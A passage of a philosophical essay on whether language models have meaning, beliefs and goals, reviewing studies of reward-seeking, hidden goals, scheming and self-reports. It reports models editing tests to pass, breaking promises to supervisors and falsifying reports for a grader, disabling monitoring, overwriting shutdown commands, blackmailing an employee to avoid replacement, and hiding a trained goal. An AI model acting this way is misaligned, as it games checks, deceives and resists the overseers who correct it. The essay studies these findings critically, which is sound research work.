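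Lederman and Mahowald think inheritance can explain much of what models write. A photocopy of a page about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare even if the wind blew the page into the copier. A model also writes new sentences, but they are reliably intelligible because its training text was intelligible, and Lederman and Mahowald argue that this is enough for the new sentences to inherit meaning too. If a program that picked words at random happened to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the name might still refer to Shakespeare, but the sentence as a whole would mean nothing.

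A new name breaks this chain, so Lederman and Mahowald consider four other ways in which human intentions could give it a reference. One is the human feedback that Coelho Mollo and Millière emphasise, but models trained without it also write text that seems meaningful, and Lederman and Mahowald expect they could do the naming task well enough. Another is the developers' intentions. Because its makers intended its numbers to stand for temperatures, a thermometer can report a temperature that nobody has ever thought of. But two teams could build identical models, one for conversation and one for measuring how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if only the first model's names referred to anything.

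The user who wrote the prompt might intend the new name to refer to whoever fits the description. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the name would still refer to Robespierre if a random process had produced the same prompt. The remaining option is that the reader determines what the name refers to, as in Cappelen and Dever's account. Lederman and Mahowald find this option the most promising, but they imagine a frog that evolved to make a croak that sounds like "rain" only on nights before rain. A listener could learn about the weather from the croak, so Cappelen and Dever's account seems to imply that it is a word, which most of us would deny.

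A defender of inheritance could also reply that the new name "Marion Starlight" borrows its reference from the words around it. Those words, such as "Committee of Public Safety", do have a history in the training text, and together they pick out Robespierre. To block this reply, Lederman and Mahowald use a second example, in which a model draws a new picture out of text characters, names its parts and then describes it. No earlier text referred to those parts, because they didn't exist until the model drew them. The defender can still say that the model picks them out with old words such as "left" and "circle". But someone normally has to introduce a name for the thing that fits a description, and doing so again seems to involve an intention.

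Lederman and Mahowald themselves suggest that the model may have intentions. Interpretationists would accept this if attributing intentions to the model predicts its behaviour accurately, in a wide range of circumstances and without too much calculation. "Marion Starlight" would then refer to Robespierre because the model intended it to, as it would if a novelist had invented the name. This explains how a new name can refer, but it relies on attributing intentions to the model, which history was supposed to help us do. The evidence for those intentions would come from the model's behaviour, including whether it keeps using the name for Robespierre when someone asks about his childhood or his enemies.

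## Disputed beliefs and goals in language models

A language model can mean Robespierre by a name it invented only if it has intentions. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether models have inner states that represent the world, and whether they are disposed to act in the organised way that beliefs and desires would explain. They think the evidence for inner representations is strong, but leave the question about action open.

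### Representations without settled goals

Philosophers disagree about what makes something a representation, so Goldstein and Levinstein test language models against conditions from several theories. Depending on the theory, a representation must carry information about the world, affect what the system does, take part in sensible reasoning, mirror the structure of what it represents, or come from a process of selection such as evolution or training. They argue that models meet all of these conditions, so one can accept that models have representations without choosing between the theories.

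They also reject the suggestion that models only memorise text. One of their examples is a network that researchers trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. The network first memorised the answers to the training sums, so it got all of those right but did badly on new ones. Later it developed a general method that worked on new sums too, and then it lost the memorised answers.

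A model could have good representations and still behave too haphazardly to have beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Levinstein find some evidence of organised behaviour in games. In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and a responder either accepts or leaves both with nothing. GPT-3 made more generous offers after playing the responder, and GPT-4 asked for less as the responder after playing the proposer. Agents that write software provide better evidence. They break a large task into smaller ones, test their code and try something else when a plan fails.

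Goldstein and Levinstein have reservations about these agents because users set the agents' goals and the agents start each session with no memory of the last. Neither point seems decisive. An employee can want to finish a job that her manager chose, and someone with severe amnesia still has beliefs about the room she is in. A more serious problem is that early training, later fine-tuning, the developer's instructions and the user's request all influence an agent, with no clear order of priority, so there may be no single set of goals that explains what it does.

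Models can also give very different answers after a small change in the wording of a question. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires, but they suggest two replies. Perhaps each conversation creates a separate agent, so the agent playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poem the same model is writing in another conversation. Or perhaps the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and tells different people different things to achieve it. Its contradictions would then be evidence of lying rather than of a lack of beliefs. The two replies lead to different predictions. If the model always wants to please, knowing what a user hopes to hear should help to predict its answers in every conversation.

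### Inferring beliefs and goals together

To test whether a model is trying to please its users, researchers need to know what it believes those users want. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) describe the general problem in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. If we know any two of what a system believes, what it wants and what it does, we can often work out the third. Most animals want to eat, escape danger, fight rivals or mate, so we can usually guess what an animal wants and infer its beliefs from what it does. Nobody knows which desires, if any, to attribute to a language model. Its training rewards accurate predictions, but this doesn't mean it thinks about accuracy, just as animals don't think about leaving as many descendants as possible. Everitt and colleagues could measure how hard models tried because their instructions stated a goal, but those measurements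 don't show what a model wants when nobody has given it a goal.

A person's actions can show which of her statements she believes. If she says the ice on a pond is safe but takes the long way round, she probably doesn't believe it. A model that only converses does nothing but make statements, so if it contradicts itself, there may be no other behaviour to show which statement it believes. Smith and colleagues therefore think it may help to study agents, whose actions can conflict with what they say.

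The context can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues used the standing instructions that developers can give a model to tell Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini then said it was Qwen, and it was very hard to make it say otherwise. This didn't happen when they told it to pretend to be Qwen or a less plausible character. They conclude that the original instruction probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity. If so, Gemini was mistaken rather than lying when it said it was Qwen.

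In another test, the instructions cast Gemini as a secret service agent who knows about a security breach. When the president asked whether the documents were safe, Gemini said they were, and described its posture and steady gaze as a novelist would. An existing test of honesty would count this answer as a lie because it contradicts what the instructions said. Smith and colleagues doubt that Gemini believed it was guarding anything, and in tests of this kind it nearly always dropped the role when they told it to stop. A false statement may therefore express a mistaken belief or be part of a story, depending on the context. To tell which, researchers have to test how the model responds to other instructions and questions.

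### An experiment with contrasting beliefs

Researchers can make a model's goal easier to identify by controlling what the model believes. In reinforcement learning, a program called a grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The model may learn to do what its developers intended, or to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, both goals lead to the same behaviour, as in CoinRun's training levels. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two goals by giving copies of a model opposite beliefs about the grader.

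They used a language model to write thousands of fictional articles, memos and other documents, then trained the copies on them. In one set of documents, the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, while users prefer longer loops. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. If R is the proportion of a copy's programs that use comprehensions, the measure is

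gap = R(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − R(grader wants loops, users want comprehensions).

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's wishes. The documents fix what each party wants, so the model's choice of style indicates whose wishes it is following. Adams and Dickinson did something similar with rats, but they changed how much the rats wanted the food without changing the rats' beliefs about the lever.

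The two parties have to disagree, because a model that learns what one party wants may infer that the other wants it too. In a preliminary experiment, Højmark and colleagues used a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. After further training on documents which said that EU law required comprehensions, the model concluded that the leadership must support the law, and used comprehensions. Without its written reasoning, the researchers might have thought it was trying to obey the EU.

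Even a model that clearly prefers the grader over users might do so because it wants to defy users. Højmark and colleagues also tested which party the model favored in every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. They used four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. On average, later versions sided more strongly with the grader, while their choices between the other parties changed comparatively little. If the model had increasingly wanted to defy users, it should also have sided more with the leadership against them.

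The most striking results came from a test of honesty in which the model could complete a programming task only by promising a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then using it anyway. A late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents had said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty, but only 9% of the time when they had said the reverse. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's rate was already close to 87% before it had seen any documents, so the large change came from believing that the grader rewarded honesty. The two versions differed in a similar way in a test where the model could falsify reports.

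To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three other models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the party each model was trained to please, but on three of four sets of programming tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader over users. Højmark and colleagues think this model hadn't learned its role well, and note that it still favoured users more than the original model had. Their explanation is plausible, but the result suggests that comparing two versions of a model is more reliable than using a single score.

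Smith and colleagues had already warned that training on documents doesn't always make a model believe their claims, especially if the claims are implausible. The early version of o3 would have shown a smaller gap if it had learned less from the documents, even if it cared just as much about the grader. Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations and found that none adequately accounted for the change. They admit that a gap of zero would be hard to interpret, because the documents might not have changed the model's beliefs. They also admit that they studied only one training run and mostly short tasks.

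The experiment also doesn't show why the model follows the grader. Its goal may be approval for its own sake, or it may be to avoid further training that would change some other goal. Either goal would produce the same behaviour as long as a grader had power over the model.

### Looking for a goal that training put there

Researchers can also train a model to have a particular goal and test whether people who haven't been told the goal can discover it. Four teams investigated such a model in a 2025 auditing game. According to Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), who later released a replica for others to test, the model had learned to exploit flaws in the systems that score models during training and to hide this. Its makers had trained it using documents about what those systems score highly, much as Højmark and colleagues did later.

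The organisers of such a game can check the teams' answers against the model's training history, but nobody can do this for a model whose goal is unknown. The training data could be an especially useful clue, because an investigator who finds the documents can read about the preferences the model was meant to exploit. But the data show only what the makers tried to teach the model, and it may have learned something else, as the CoinRun agents did. An investigator would still need evidence from the model's behaviour or inner states that it had adopted the intended goal. The model's own denials would be weak evidence against this, since its makers had trained it to hide the goal.

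In 2026, Højmark and colleagues tested their method on two models trained by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Redwood had rewarded the models for passing tests of their code, and they had learned to pass by editing the tests. The training raised the average gap in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in a model based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in one based on Kimi K2.5. Redwood had independently formed the impression that the first model had learned to seek reward more strongly than the second. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the larger gaps suggest that the models had learned to care about the grader in general, not just to edit tests.

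### The comparison with ape language

Researchers looking for a particular behaviour may be too quick to conclude that they have found it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares studies of "scheming", in which AI systems secretly pursue goals that people don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". By 1978 many researchers thought people would soon be able to talk to apes.

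The psychologist Herbert Terrace had also hoped that chimpanzees could learn language, but when he recorded his chimpanzee Nim's exchanges with trainers and analysed them statistically, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" had 16 signs and mostly repeated a demand for an orange. A simpler explanation was that Nim had learned to keep signing until a treat arrived. Summerfield and colleagues blame the earlier excitement on researchers' attachment to their animals and hypotheses, reliance on anecdotes, lack of control conditions, and failure to say what would count as evidence of language.

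Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in research on scheming. In one experiment, researchers told a model to pursue a given goal at all costs. The model then learned that its developers wanted something else, and sometimes disabled a system for monitoring it. This shows that the model could do this, but given the instructions, it is weak evidence that the model was inclined to. They accept that AI systems may be scheming and could pose serious risks, which is why they want better experiments.

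Another test seemed to reveal a desire for self-preservation. A model works through maths problems until it learns that asking for the next one will shut it down. Some models overwrote the shutdown command, even when instructed not to. Other researchers then ran a similar test 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro for each version of the instructions. They counted the model as complying only if it asked for the next problem straight away.

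| What the instructions said | How often Gemini complied |
|---|---|
| Nothing about a shutdown | 7% |
| Allow the shutdown if a warning appears | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown matters more than finishing the problems | 100% |
| The same, and the shutdown will wipe the model so that a newer one can replace it | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time with the two clearest versions. All three models complied, even without clearer instructions, when the shutdown came after they had handed in their answers. A model that valued its own survival should have resisted most when the shutdown would wipe it. These models apparently resisted because they were trying to finish the task and didn't know which instruction took priority. Gemini often wrote in its reasoning that getting past the shutdown might be the real puzzle. The results don't rule out a weak desire to survive, since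 clear instructions could override it. The team that devised the original test found that its own clearer instructions didn't always stop the resistance.

People worried by the original result reply that they never claimed the models had a separate survival instinct. A system that is switched off can't finish its task, so a capable system has a reason to resist shutdown whatever its goal. On this view, the clearer instructions outweighed the model's reasoning, and their effect doesn't show that the reasoning was absent. This is a good reply, and the two sides can agree that the models were trying to finish the task, but they disagree about how worrying that is. Developers may be able to prevent the problem by changing the instructions if a model's goals come from them, but that may not work if training has given the model goals that persist across conversations.

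Summerfield and colleagues describe a fictional scenario in which a model blackmailed an employee after reading about his affair in an email. Most models still did this when they had no explicit goal and were going to be replaced by a system with the same aims. Some wrote that self-preservation was critical. Others didn't believe the new system would have the same aims, or assumed that replacing them must be bad for the company. So the models had a motive that didn't come from an explicit goal in their instructions, but it wasn't clearly a desire to survive.

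Some researchers also reply that control conditions matter less when they are looking for failures. They are right that one real example of blackmail refutes the claim that a model never blackmails anyone, but it doesn't establish how often the behaviour happens or what goal explains it. Anthropic advises caution about the frequencies in its own audits because its researchers were searching for interesting failures and had adapted their scenarios to particular models. A real behaviour can also have more than one explanation. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan, but she may have been naming two things she saw instead of inventing a word for the swan.

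### What models say about themselves

Asking the model may not settle such questions, because its account of its own reasoning can be wrong. Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds. When they asked how it had worked out a sum, it described the method children learn at school, adding the units and carrying the one. Inside the model, one group of features estimated the size of the answer while another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two.

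The model's false account was not necessarily a lie. Its training text contains many explanations of the school method, so it could have learned to repeat them without being able to observe its own calculations. Summerfield and colleagues describe a similar gap between explanation and process in experiments that gave models a hint about the answer to a question. The models often switched to the suggested answer, but their written reasoning revealed this in only 20–30% of cases. Some researchers saw these omissions as attempts to deceive. To establish that, they would also need evidence that the models knew the hint had influenced them and wanted to hide it.

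The written reasoning is more useful when it fits what the model does. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues' (2026) shorter account of the experiment, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, describes a case in which a user asked o3 for a random odd number, but a stray note in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number, and answered 4. The reasoning explains a choice that would otherwise look like a mistake, and a researcher could test the explanation by changing the note.

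If a model doesn't mention a goal, that is weaker evidence that it lacks one. In tests of reward-seeking, two versions of o3 wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took final actions aimed at it in 39–42%. Højmark and colleagues also report that Anthropic monitored the activations of Claude Opus 4.8 during training. In about 5% of sampled episodes, the monitor detected signs that the model was aware of being graded, even when neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. Recent models also often suspect that they are being tested, which weakens behavioural evidence because they may behave as they think the testers want.

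### A log of a system's attitudes

Chalmers's proposed thought log, a running list of attitudes worked out from a system's computation and surroundings, would remove the need to rely on a model's self-reports. Chalmers accepts that the list can't be complete. A system that believes it is raining arguably also believes that either it is raining or Paris is in Spain, and endless other claims could replace the one about Paris. The log could include only active judgements, or only the attitudes that a researcher searches for. Ideally it would also record which attitudes led to others and which mechanisms were responsible. For Claude's addition, the log would list the estimate and the last digit but not the carried one.

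Existing methods provide parts of such a log, but each has gaps. In one experiment that Chalmers describes, researchers altered a middle layer of a language model so that its answers placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, as if the researchers had changed a belief. But when they prompted it with "Rome has a tower called", it didn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower". Someone reading a log that listed the belief that the tower was in Rome would correctly predict the travel advice but wrongly expect the model to complete this prompt with "the Eiffel Tower".

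Another method uses probes to identify the names and countries in a text and work out from the model's activations which belong together. It can recover a whole proposition, such as that Greg lives in Italy, but only if researchers decide in advance to look for people and countries. Breaking a model's activity into features can turn up concepts that nobody was looking for, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, but a list of concepts doesn't show what the model believes about them. Researchers also found a feature that is active when a model flatters the user. Chalmers points out that this feature might indicate that the model is thinking about flattery, that it has flattery as a goal, or only that it tends to flatter.

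Goals are the hardest part because researchers rarely know enough about a model's goals to train a probe for them. Højmark and colleagues' method provides some of the missing information, but they had to train 36 copies of each version of o3 to get it, which would be far too slow for a log meant to keep up with a system as it works.

A 2026 conference abstract, *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, raises the deeper objection that, if interpretationism is right, several incompatible sets of beliefs and goals might fit a system equally well. A log would then have no unique list to recover, and its contents would depend partly on the choices of the log's designers. The abstract concludes that Chalmers's supporters must either give up interpretationism or find strict constraints that rule out all but one interpretation.

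Chalmers isn't committed to interpretationism. He expects a good theory of content to be based on both what information a state carries and how the system uses it. Such a theory would exclude many interpretations that fit only the behaviour, but until someone completes one, the objection still applies to any log researchers could build.

Some of this uncertainty is harmless. Smith and colleagues imagine someone who arrives at work without her keycard and says she left it at home. There may be no fact about whether she believes it is in the bedroom or in a coat pocket, but we can still predict that she will look for it at home. The uncertainty about o3 matters more. If it wants the grader's approval for its own sake, it might keep seeking approval from a grader that could no longer affect its training, but it would have no reason to if it only wants to avoid being changed. The present evidence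 is too weak to list either goal in a log. To choose between them, researchers would have to convince the model that the grader could no longer affect its training.
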